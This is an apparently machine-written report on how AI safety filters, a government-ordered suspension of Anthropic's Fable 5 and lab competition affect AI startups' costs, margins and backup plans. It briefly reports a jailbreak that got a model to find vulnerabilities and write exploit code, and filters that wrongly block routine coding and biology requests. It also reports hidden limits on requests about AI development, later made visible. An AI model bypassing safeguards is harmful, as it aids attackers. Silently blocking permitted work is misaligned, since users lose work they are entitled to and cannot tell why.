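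But a filter takes up chips as well as costing money. If it leaves a lab with 5% fewer tokens to sell, and each 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%, the lab can raise its price by about 2.5% and still sell all its remaining tokens. The lab could avoid this shortage by moving chips from research to serving customers. Near-full pass-through is therefore most plausible over several years, once labs have had time to add capacity.

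When a cost grows with use, it matters little whether the law makes the lab or the startup pay it. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends this old result about taxes to markets with imperfect competition. If the startup had to run the $10 filter in the first example, the lab would cut its price to $55, and the startup would still pay $65 in total. It matters more who pays for legal paperwork, which costs a startup the same however many tokens it buys.

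### From the lab's chips to the startup's profit

Suppose a lab charges $100 for some quantity of tokens and spends $50 of that on compute. A 5% compute overhead adds $2.50, so if the lab passes on the whole cost, its price rises by 2.5%. The table shows how price rises of 2.5% and 10% would affect a startup that has $100 in revenue and can't raise its own price.

| | Before | Model price up 2.5% | Model price up 10% |
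|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Models | $40 | $41 | $44 |
| Other direct costs | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Other expenses | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| **Operating profit** | **$5** | **$4** | **$1** |

The gross margin falls only from 50% to 49% in the first case and to 46% in the second, but operating profit falls by 20% and 80% respectively. A 12.5% price rise would eliminate it. The lab's price would rise by 10% in this way only if safety measures added 20% to all of its computing. OpenAI's monitoring adds about that much, but only to the part of the company's work that is monitored.

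The startup could recover the extra $1 by raising its price by 1% if no customers left, but it would more likely recover only part of it. RBB Economics explains that the share of a cost that reaches the final customer is the share the lab passes on multiplied by the share the startup passes on. If the lab passes on 75% and the startup 50%, the final customer pays 37.5% of the original cost.

The assumption that compute is half the price fits some of the evidence. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, or 57% of its revenue, according to leaked accounts reported by Fortune (2026). In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) models a company that runs AI models for customers and spends $9 of every $15 it charges, or 60%, on compute.

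Anthropic's compute bill, including research, was also 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but serving customers took only about 15% in the first half of the year. A 5% overhead on serving alone would add about 0.7% to Anthropic's prices, cutting the startup's profit from $5 to $4.70. The 2.5% in the example is therefore a reasonable estimate for a cost that affects all of a lab's computing, but probably too high for a filter on customers' requests.

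It could also be too low. A lab that always charges twice its compute cost would raise its price by $5, which is 200% pass-through, and the startup's profit would fall to $3. RBB Economics says pass-through can exceed 100% if the customers who remain after a price rise are much less sensitive to price than those who left.

### What startups pay for models

Private companies such as Cognition, Lovable and Replit don't have to publish their margins, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks and investors. Cursor is the best-documented case. Ding writes in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that, according to people close to the company, its gross margin was slightly positive at first. The margin fell to minus 23% in the quarter to January 2026 but was slightly positive again by April, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Sacra credits the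 recovery to Cursor's own Composer models and its use of cheaper models for some requests.

The Information reported that Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $2.7 billion in about five months, so slow growth was not the reason for its poor margins. The market research firm IDC (2026) points out that revenue can grow faster than margins improve when every extra request goes to the same expensive supplier.

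OpenAI had expected Cursor to pay it more than $1 billion a year, according to a Wired report summarised by Simplify. That would be about a quarter of the $4 billion in annualised revenue that Sacra estimated for Cursor in May. Cursor's founder, Michael Truell, said in September that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. If the payment and traffic figures are both right, Cursor had either moved a lot of work to other models by then or used OpenAI's for unusually expensive requests.

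Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% between January and June 2026, according to a Bloomberg source cited in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Its direct costs therefore rose from about $50 to $150 for every $100 of revenue. Harvey says its token use has risen twentyfold this year, after an update made its agents much more popular. Even if models had been its only direct cost, a 2.5% rise in model prices in January would have reduced its gross margin only to 48.75%.

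Tunguz assumes a 40% gross margin for a typical AI application, which would leave it somewhat more exposed than the startup in the example. If models make up nearly all of its direct costs, they take about 60% of its revenue, and a 2.5% price rise costs it about 1.5% of revenue. For a company in Cursor's position in January, with direct costs of $123 per $100 of revenue, the same rise could cost close to 3% of revenue.

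### Why flat subscriptions are dangerous

A startup that charges everyone the same monthly fee earns nothing extra when customers use more tokens. Suppose it has 100 subscribers at $20 a month. Ninety of them use $5 of tokens each and ten use $100 each, so it collects $2,000 and pays the lab $1,450, for a gross margin of 27.5%. The ten heavy users account for more than two-thirds of the bill.

If a new agent feature doubles everyone's use, the bill rises to $2,900 and the gross margin falls to minus 45%. At the original level of use, a 2.5% price rise would have added only $36 to the bill.

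Raising the fee may not solve the problem, because the customers who use the product least have the most reason to leave. If the startup charges $30 and loses 30 of its light users, it collects $2,100 and pays $2,600, so it still loses money. Heavy users are also now a larger share of its customers.

Cursor tried to limit this risk in June 2025. Its $20 plan had included a fixed number of fast requests a month, although a long agent task could cost Cursor many times as much as a simple question. Cursor replaced those requests with $20 of model use at API prices. Some customers used this up quickly and received unexpected charges, and in July Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

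The debate about Cursor's pricing continued after the change. TBPN Digest's *Cursor's unit economics problem* (August 2025) argued that Cursor had to either keep absorbing high API costs or switch users to weaker models and lose them. It also argued that unlimited use makes it impossible to tell whether customers like the product or just the subsidy. This seems too strong, since Cursor's revenue kept growing rapidly, but a startup can't be sure how many customers would pay the full cost until it asks them to.

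Labs also lose money on their heaviest subscribers, but they can cover those losses with money from their API business or investors for longer than most startups can.

### How safety compares with other price changes

No lab appears to have attributed a price rise to safety. Prices have mostly been falling, for reasons largely unrelated to safety. According to the filing quoted by Nolan, new model versions and contract terms led to price cuts and discounts that took $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth. Without those reductions, and with the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. The average customer's price therefore fell by more in one quarter than a 5% safety overhead would raise it if fully passed on.

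List prices have changed by more than the average. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came with a cut of the same size. Forkast reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, it kept the price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens but cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25. Anthropic introduced new safeguards for business customers on the same day.

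The cut in the cache price saves a startup that runs agents a lot of money. In the earlier example of a 20-step session, the model takes in 100,000 new tokens, rereads 950,000 and outputs 15,000. Ignoring any charge for storing the cache, the session cost $2.70 at the old cache price and costs $1.99 at the new one. This 26% saving is about ten times the size of the 2.5% safety increase.

Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites a calculation by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the price of GPT-3's level of performance fell from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens between 2021 and 2024. A 2.5% safety charge would have raised the 2024 price to about 6.2 cents, though few startups still want a model that weak.

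More expensive computing is a larger threat to startups. Tunguz calculates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, earns about $9 million a year per megawatt across its existing capacity. Its chief executive says new four- or five-year contracts are moving to between $20 million and $25 million. Anthropic has disclosed paying up to $13 an hour for a chip at short notice.

The next table applies some of these changes to the same startup, one at a time, assuming the startup can't raise its price and the lab passes on all of its costs.

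| Change | Model costs | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $5 |
| Safety measures add 5% to the lab's compute costs | $41 | $4 |
| The lab cuts its price by 20% | $32 | $13 |
| Each task uses 25% more tokens | $50 | −$5 |
| The lab's compute costs double | $60 | −$15 |
| Each task uses twice as many tokens | $80 | −$35 |

Token prices fell during the recent rise in chip rents, so labs have not obviously passed the increase on to customers. More efficient models and chips probably offset some of it, and competition may have discouraged labs from raising prices. Anthropic dropped a plan to charge by use when subscribers run Claude through other companies' tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* suggests that one reason was OpenAI's reported interest in steep API price cuts. If labs are reluctant to charge customers for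 much more expensive chips, they may also be reluctant to charge them for safety filters.

Safeguards can also raise a startup's cost of using a model without changing the token price. Suppose a coding session costs 62.5 cents in tokens, and whenever a filter wrongly stops one, an employee paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes finishing the job. If this happens in 0.05% of sessions, it adds half a cent, or 0.8%, to the average cost. At 0.38% of sessions, it adds 3.8 cents, or 6%, which is more than twice the 2.5% price rise.

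### What a startup can do about its model bill

The most direct response is to charge customers for what they use. In *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem*, the venture capitalist Rajaram (2026) recommends combining usage fees with caps and close tracking of token costs. In the subscription example, suppose the $20 fee covers only $15 of tokens and customers pay API prices for the rest. After use doubles, each of the ten heavy users pays an extra $185 and the gross margin is about 25%. If they all leave instead, the margin is 50%. Sacra estimates that large companies, which pay partly by use, already supply about 60% of Cursor's revenue.

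Usage fees move the risk to the customer, who may not want it. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Spending caps prevent such accidents but limit the startup's revenue. How much the startup can charge depends on what its product is worth to customers. Tunguz expects a product that cuts customers' costs by 70% to have much more pricing power than one that cuts them by 30%. Bain's survey is discouraging, since 40% of the companies reported savings of less than 10%.

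Startups can also send easy requests to cheaper models, a practice called routing. At Anthropic's list prices, the one-hour coding session costs 50 cents on Opus 5.5 and 12.5 cents on Haiku 4.5. Moving 40% of sessions to Haiku would cut the average cost by 30%, to 35 cents. For the startup in the example, that would reduce model costs from $40 to $28 and raise operating profit from $5 to $17, far more than it needs to offset a 2.5% price rise.

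The cheaper model may fail more often. If each failure takes ten minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, Haiku's saving of 37.5 cents per session is gone once it fails in about 4 more sessions per 100 than Opus. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a report for investors, estimates that a typical business task costs $2.56 to complete with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model, including the cost of human time spent on failures. The result depends heavily on how often a task fails and who has to fix it, so a startup would have to measure these costs for its own product.

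Some companies have lowered their cost per request this way without using AI less. Uber, a large customer rather than a startup, cut its cost per 1,000 model requests by almost 34% from its peak (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger than Existential*). Its total spending still rose because its agents made many more requests.

Caching is usually easier to adopt because the startup keeps the same model. Caching requires putting the material that stays the same, such as instructions and files, at the start of each request. It cuts the input cost of the 20-step Fable 5.1 session from $10.50 to about $1.24. But a startup that already caches most of its input has little left to gain.

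Large buyers can get a discount from Anthropic by signing a multi-year contract, which Kahn reports they can't cancel. A startup that spends $40 a year on models might save $4 by promising to spend at least $36 a year. But if it then moves 30% of the work to another supplier, it needs only about $25 of tokens at the discounted price but still owes $36. A long contract protects the startup from a price rise but can also keep it from saving money when a cheaper model appears.

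A startup's most ambitious response is to run its own model. Harvey's gross margin turned positive again after it released a model based on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August and made other changes. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, now sends 80% of queries to its own models. RBB Economics explains that this can save money even if the startup is no more efficient than the lab, because a company that supplies itself usually avoids paying a supplier's profit. Cursor gained a similar advantage by joining SpaceX, and says that access to SpaceX's chips will allow more capable models at lower cost.

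But training and running a model are also expensive, and few startups have Harvey's $15.6 billion valuation to help them raise the money. Even Harvey can't stop using the labs' models entirely. Anthropic said in a slide at an investor forum that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Harvey has few alternatives for those tasks, so the labs can pass on more of their costs.

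## What happens to a startup when a model is restricted, delayed or withdrawn?

A startup that loses one model can usually fall back on an older one from the same lab, as most of Anthropic's customers could in June 2026. Lasting limits on what a model will do, or who may use it, are harder to work around, especially for startups in security and biology. Losing every model from a supplier would be much worse, but keeping a tested backup from another supplier may cost a small startup more than it saves.

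### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

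The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. This is Anthropic's account, and outsiders could not check the government's reasoning because the order was still unpublished when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

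Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Kahn reported that its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after the government approved it on June 26. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable returned the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, so using a second cloud provider did not protect startups from the outage.

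Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the disputed technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A lawyer writing for the law firm Steptoe had already struggled to get Fable to answer ordinary patent questions because the patents covered drugs, and found it "even touchier" after its return.

During the outage, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every product that could call the two models, reroute those requests and record which substitute they used (*AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Interest in open-weight models grew, but The AI Daily Brief thought it would be "wildly overstating it" to say everyone switched. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few products can have depended on it, and most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. The June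 outage is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a lab withdrew a model that startups had relied on for six months.

OpenAI's customers also had to wait for a model that month. Two days before the controls on Fable ended, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The wait was short, and ordinary subscribers were using GPT-5.6 Sol by July 12. That day, the developer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because they were unsure how long Anthropic's subscriptions would include Fable. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a lab can lose customers over doubts about access even after a model returns.

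Kahn had warned that the order might deter investors from Anthropic's share sale. Investors valued the company at $965 billion shortly before the outage and about $1.5 trillion in November, so its growth outweighed any such effect.

### Blocked topics and vetted users

Suppose a startup sells a tool that finds security holes in a customer's software, proves that an attacker could exploit them, and writes the repairs. According to Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's filters should block, the filters allowed repairs to known holes but blocked all work on exploits and a large fraction of even low-risk searches for new holes. Blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. The startup could therefore rely on Fable only for repairs.

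Fable 5.1, released in September, can also look for security holes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the security filters intervene about 60% less in an average coding session. But Fable 5.1 still sends requests to an Opus model if they involve exploit writing or penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said requests fell back to Opus in less than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide for the security startup, because the share could be most of its sessions, while for a recipe app it would be close to zero.

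The problem is worse for agents because they take many steps. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of steps, it interrupts 18% of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). Cutting the error rate by 60%, to 0.4%, reduces that to about 8%. The fallback model doesn't always complete the task, either. In one of Anthropic's tests of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

A restriction is harder to deal with if the lab hides it. Anthropic at first limited some requests to Fable 5 about developing AI models, and didn't tell users it was doing so. It made the limits visible after complaints and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Until then, a startup building its own model could have spent days searching its software for the cause of a problem that came from the hidden limits.

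The security startup can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which reduces the safeguards for companies doing defensive work. The programme has had three tiers since October 6 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). Cycode, which sells security tools for software developers, joined so it could use Claude for work that has a clear defensive purpose but would otherwise be blocked. ArmorCode, another member, uses its access to study how separate weaknesses can combine into a larger risk (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

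The table shows roughly what a startup loses if Anthropic approves it for Opus but not for the newest Mythos. The scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 (November) | Opus 5.5, without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity scenarios | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Finding known vulnerabilities again | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

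Opus 5.5 beat the September Mythos on all three tests, so a startup with this access is probably only a few months behind. The startup would get somewhat lower scores in practice, because some safeguards still apply to approved users. A startup without approval is in a much worse position.

Companies may have to compete for approval to use a restricted model. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for an earlier version of Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By June more than 200 companies and governments had access. A large security company can assign someone to lobby full-time, while a five-person startup may have to wait.

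When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests to the model and sent them to Opus 5 instead. In August it cut these fallbacks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A startup that explains lab results to patients could then use Fable 5 for most of its work, but one that designs drugs gained little because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

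Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists, but when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it. A drug startup in Switzerland could not get it, however careful its scientists were. Anthropic argues that without the broad filter it would have had to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months. If so, the filter was better than a delay for a startup that makes accounting software, but it made little difference to the drug startup.

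### Stored data and identity checks

By default, Anthropic keeps customers' inputs to Fable and Mythos, and the models' outputs, for at least 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Forrester notes that this overrode earlier agreements not to store data. A startup that has promised its customers that no supplier will keep their data can't use these models without changing its contracts. If it has 200 business customers and each contract change takes three hours of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour, the changes would cost $120,000.

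Anthropic later let eligible customers opt out temporarily for their own internal applications. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, companies that build products on Claude need separate terms with Anthropic before they can offer the opt-out to their customers. A bank that uses Claude directly may therefore get the opt-out more easily than a startup that wants to sell the bank a product.

The longer-term answer is to keep the data in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems check it and send any warnings to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the startups Cognition, Factory and Rogo among the supporters. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, and storing ten billion tokens of English text (about 40 gigabytes) would cost $4 a month at 10 cents a gigabyte. The main burden on a startup is the time it takes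 to set this up and get customers to agree.

OpenAI, by contrast, was testing a system in August that sends it a narrow safety signal without requiring it to keep business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If the system works well, a startup with strict privacy terms has a reason to prefer OpenAI that is unrelated to price or quality.

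Anthropic requires identity checks for certain uses of Claude, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* says some users may leave as a result. Suppose a startup gets 1,000 new subscribers a month, each paying $20 a month, and has to check them all at $1 per person. If a tenth give up, the startup spends $1,000 on each month's checks and loses 100 subscribers who would have paid a total of $2,000 a month.

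The checks might also have made the June outage smaller. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans. But a lab usually sees only a startup's account, so startups would also have had to collect their users' nationalities.

### Who gains when the labs slow down?

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI worried some of their startup customers by talking publicly about slowing AI development, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Other public evidence about startups' reactions is thin. Founders who spoke to Dotan and colleagues early that month saw the wider uproar over AI safety mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Some saw a benefit. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said the company was using frontier models to replace some of its expensive security consultants.

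Investors don't seem to have panicked. Cognition announced its $2 billion funding round at about the same time, although it had probably agreed the terms before the uproar. Dotan and colleagues cite data from the payments company Ramp in which AI spending per employee dipped in August, so if startups' sales were weak that autumn, talk of a slowdown may not have been the cause.

A slowdown helps some startups and hurts others. Suppose a startup sells an agent that processes insurance claims. Current models get 85% of claims right, customers insist on 95%, and the startup spends $1 million a month while it waits for a better model. If the next model is six weeks late, the startup needs about $1.4 million more from its investors.

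Another startup makes $300,000 a month in profit from a tool that turns meeting notes into reports. The next model will do this well enough without the tool. If that model is delayed by six weeks, the startup earns about $415,000 in extra profit and has some time to build a product that is harder to replace.

Both effects are much smaller if only one lab slows down, because the insurance startup can buy access to another lab's new model, and that model still threatens the reporting tool. Anthropic's six-week training delay should therefore matter less to most startups than a law that delayed every lab.

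### Backups

The easiest backup to arrange is an older model from the same lab, because it needs no new contract. In June, this was enough for most customers. It doesn't help if the startup loses access to all of the lab's models.

Using a second lab's models protects a startup against that, but not against an order that covers the whole industry. Anthropic said in June that applying the government's standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 came during the same outage, so a startup could have had access to neither company's newest model. The startup's existing products would still have run on OpenAI's older models.

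Routing software can switch suppliers automatically when a model stops responding. It also needs to detect less obvious failures, such as a fallback to a weaker model. Startups can also let customers connect their own accounts with a lab, but IDC points out that this doesn't replace the startup's own billing and choice of models.

**Contract terms.** A startup can ask for notice before a lab retires a model, and for a refund if the model is unavailable. But no contract can oblige a lab to disobey a government order, and Anthropic had to act on the June order immediately. A refund also leaves most of the loss uncovered. A startup that spends 40% of its revenue on models would get that 40% back but still lose the other 60%. If a startup has promised to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, a term that lowers the minimum whenever the lab withdraws a model is more useful.

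Nobody can recall a copy of an open-weight model that a startup has already downloaded. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper, though the gap depends on which models are compared. *State of AI coding July 2026*, a developer's blog post (Turkovic, 2026), compares DeepSeek at about 30 cents per million tokens with Claude at $10, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. The $10 was the input price of Fable, Anthropic's most expensive generally available model. The ratio is about 13 to 1 against Opus 5.5 at $4, and about 3 to 1 against Haiku 4.5 at $1.

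Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, so a security startup that switched to an open model in June would have had roughly the best closed model of the previous winter. That is a serious handicap for finding new vulnerabilities but hardly matters for simpler work. Turkovic reports that the founder of Lindy, which makes AI assistants, saved millions by leaving Anthropic because, in his view, writing email doesn't require the most powerful model.

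There seems to be no reliable count of how often companies switch. The known examples suggest many mix models instead of leaving a lab. According to The AI Daily Brief, Harvey and the hosting company Fireworks had an open-weight model do legal tasks with advice from Opus. The combination did better than Opus alone and cost a fraction as much, but it still needed Opus.

A startup can run an open-weight model itself or pay a host by the token. If the model needs eight chips at $2.50 an hour each, keeping them on all year costs about $175,000. The same money would buy 584 billion tokens from a host at 30 cents per million, so keeping idle chips as a backup makes no sense for most startups. But many other companies may need the host on the same day, and spare chips were already scarce in 2026. A startup that can't tolerate that risk would have to pay for reserved capacity.

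### What to test after a switch

Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a startup can't assume its product will work with a replacement. The startup has to check how often the new model completes real tasks, whether other software can still read its answers, and whether it uses the startup's tools correctly. The new model may also use more tokens, refuse different requests, or be easier to trick with instructions hidden in a web page. A hiring tool would also need new tests for bias.

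Even an update from the same lab can break a customer's software. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts keep the record of Claude's thinking when they edit its earlier messages, because people had done this to copy its models. Anthropic expects that a small number of customers will need to change their custom software when it extends the rule to everyone. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises researchers to record the exact model version and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

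A small test can miss a real decline. Suppose the old model succeeds on 95% of tasks and the new one on 92%. With 100 tasks each, chance alone could easily produce or hide a three-point gap. With 1,000 each, the gap is about 2.7 times the standard error, which is fairly convincing. Running 1,000 tasks at 50 cents each costs $500, and paying someone $60 an hour to spend three minutes checking each result adds $3,000.

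### Is a tested backup worth paying for?

Suppose a startup with $10 million in annual revenue spends $90,000 a year keeping a second lab's model ready. Of that, $60,000 pays for a quarter of an engineer's time, $21,000 for six rounds of testing at $3,500 each, and $9,000 for legal and security reviews.

Without the backup, 19 days with no model would cost it about $521,000 in revenue. It would save the 40% of revenue it normally spends on models, leaving a loss of $312,000. If customers who supply 5% of its revenue then left for a year, it would lose another $250,000 at a 50% gross margin, for a total of $562,000. Suppose the backup prevents 90% of that loss, since it won't work perfectly.

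The last column shows how likely such an outage would have to be each year for the backup to pay for itself.

| Annual revenue | Loss without a backup | Loss prevented | Yearly cost of backup | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $56,000 | $51,000 | $90,000 | Never worth it |
| $10 million | $562,000 | $506,000 | $90,000 | 18% |
| $100 million | $5.6 million | $5.1 million | $90,000 | 1.8% |

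A company with $100 million in revenue would probably need a more expensive backup, but even one costing $500,000 a year would break even at a 10% chance. The smallest startup could test a second model just twice a year, for $7,000. That would pay for itself at a 14% chance if it worked as well as the full version, but it probably wouldn't.

The June outage was much milder than the one in the table because Anthropic's older models kept working. If falling back on Opus 4.8 had reduced the $10 million startup's loss by 90%, to $56,000, a $90,000 backup from another lab would have cost more than it saved, even with an outage like that every year. One withdrawal is too little evidence to estimate how often a startup might lose all of a lab's models. The risk is probably higher for a startup that competes with the lab supplying its models, because the lab may have a commercial reason to cut it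 off.

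## What happens when the lab also competes with the startup?

A startup that competes with the lab that supplies its model can lose customers to a cheaper product from the lab, or lose access to the model. In coding, the labs' tools have taken more than three-quarters of the market's growth since 2025, although independent companies' sales also nearly tripled. Some of the labs' subscription prices would be very hard for a startup to match, but they are probably legal in the US.

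### Selling to the same developers

Anthropic sells models to coding startups and competes with them for developers through its own coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI does the same with Codex. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Sacra estimated the coding startup Cursor's at $4 billion in May. By August, Codex had 20 million weekly users and was growing faster than Claude Code.

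The table's figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* and Rojas's *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (2026). The 2025 figure for other companies is calculated from their growth rate.

| Companies' spending on AI coding tools | 2025 | 2026 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | about $1 billion | $24.0 billion | 78% |
| All other tools | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 22% |

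Menlo, a venture capital firm, invests in Anthropic and bases its estimates partly on a survey of about 400 US decision-makers. The estimates also make the two groups look more separate than they are. If the other companies spend 40% of their revenue on models, they pay about $4 billion to model suppliers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Legal software has a similar conflict. In late January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements. *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026) reports that within days, Thomson Reuters' shares fell by as much as 18% and LegalZoom's by nearly 20%. Those falls reflect investors' fear rather than a loss of customers. Harvey buys Anthropic's models and now competes with it, but use of Harvey's legal agents still grew rapidly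 this year.

### A $200 plan with $400 of tokens

A margin squeeze happens when a company supplies its competitors and leaves too small a gap between the price it charges them and the price of its own finished product. An equally efficient competitor then can't cover its other costs.

Suppose a lab sells a coding subscription for $200 a month, and a subscriber uses tokens that would cost a startup $400 through the API. Running the rest of the product costs either company $30 per subscriber. Nicolas reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15% of its revenue between January and September 2026. At that ratio, serving the $400 of tokens costs the lab about $60.

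| Per subscriber | Lab | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $200 | $200 |
| Tokens | −$60 | −$400 |
| Other costs | −$30 | −$30 |
| **Result** | **$110** | **−$230** |

The startup would need a 57.5% discount on its tokens to break even. The lab's true cost may be higher. One analyst cited by Nicolas estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 65% after counting fees to cloud partners and the computing that free users consume. At that margin, the tokens would cost the lab $140, and it would still make $30.

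Real plans can be far more generous than this. SemiAnalysis tested $200 plans in June and found that a ChatGPT subscriber could use $14,000 of tokens a month. That figure is the tokens' API price, though TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) treats it as OpenAI's cost. With the numbers in the table, a lab loses money on a subscriber who uses more than about $1,130 of tokens.

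But these are the heaviest users, and a subscription only has to cover its costs on average. If one subscriber in ten uses $400 of tokens and the others use $100, the average is $130. A startup paying full API prices would make $70 per subscriber on the same $200 plan, so there would be no squeeze. A lab can also limit subscribers at busy times and serve them with chips that would otherwise be idle. A lower price for such service is ordinary volume pricing, like the discounts large API customers get for committing to a minimum spend.

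The plan could exclude rivals if serving the average subscriber cost a startup more than $200. Even then, a startup could avoid this by buying a comparable model elsewhere, and the lab would have to keep its price low long enough to drive the startup out.

A lab may not want to. In the example it makes $110 from its own subscriber, but it would make $340 if a startup bought the same $400 of tokens. It would give up the extra $230 only if it expected to lose the startup's sale anyway, either because developers won't pay what the startup has to charge or because another lab offers a cheap plan. The lab may also worry that the startup will switch models. Cursor can send a developer's requests to a different lab's model, while Claude Code users normally stay with Claude.

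Competition between the labs seems to explain much of the generosity of their subscription plans. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) argues that heavily subsidised plans can make sense as a way to win customers. It attributes part of Codex's recent surge to OpenAI's habit of resetting users' limits early, and says this forced Anthropic to abandon several planned cuts to its own subscriptions.

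Startups can suffer from this price war even if neither lab is aiming at them. According to *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026), Cursor's price rises were pushing business customers to Claude Code in July, though some companies avoided both with open-source tools. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) quotes a subscriber to Cursor's $200 plan who used about 21% of a month's allowance on one small task with Opus 5.5. Satisfied subscribers are less likely to post about their allowance, but one would expect such complaints when a startup has to charge API prices for tokens that a lab includes in a subscription.

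### Two courts, two answers

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), small internet providers sued AT&T, which sold them access to its telephone lines and also sold internet service to the public. They claimed that AT&T charged them too much for the lines and its own customers too little for internet service. The US Supreme Court ruled that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its competitors doesn't have to leave them a profitable margin. Its retail price is illegal only if it is below the company's own cost and the company is likely to recover the losses later.

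The EU's Court of Justice reached nearly the opposite result in *TeliaSonera* (2011), a case about a Swedish telephone company in a similar position. It held that a squeeze by a dominant company can itself be illegal, even if each price would be legal alone and no regulation requires the company to supply anyone. The authority still has to show that the squeeze could harm competition, and the company can defend it by proving that customers benefit enough to offset the harm.

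| | US, after *linkLine* | EU, after *TeliaSonera* |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the lab's $200 price below its own cost? | Could the lab's product make money if it paid the API price? |
| In the example | No, its cost is $90 | No, it would lose $230 |
| Likely result | Legal | Possibly illegal, if the lab is dominant |

An authority would have to use average subscribers, so a lab with many light users might pass the EU test too.

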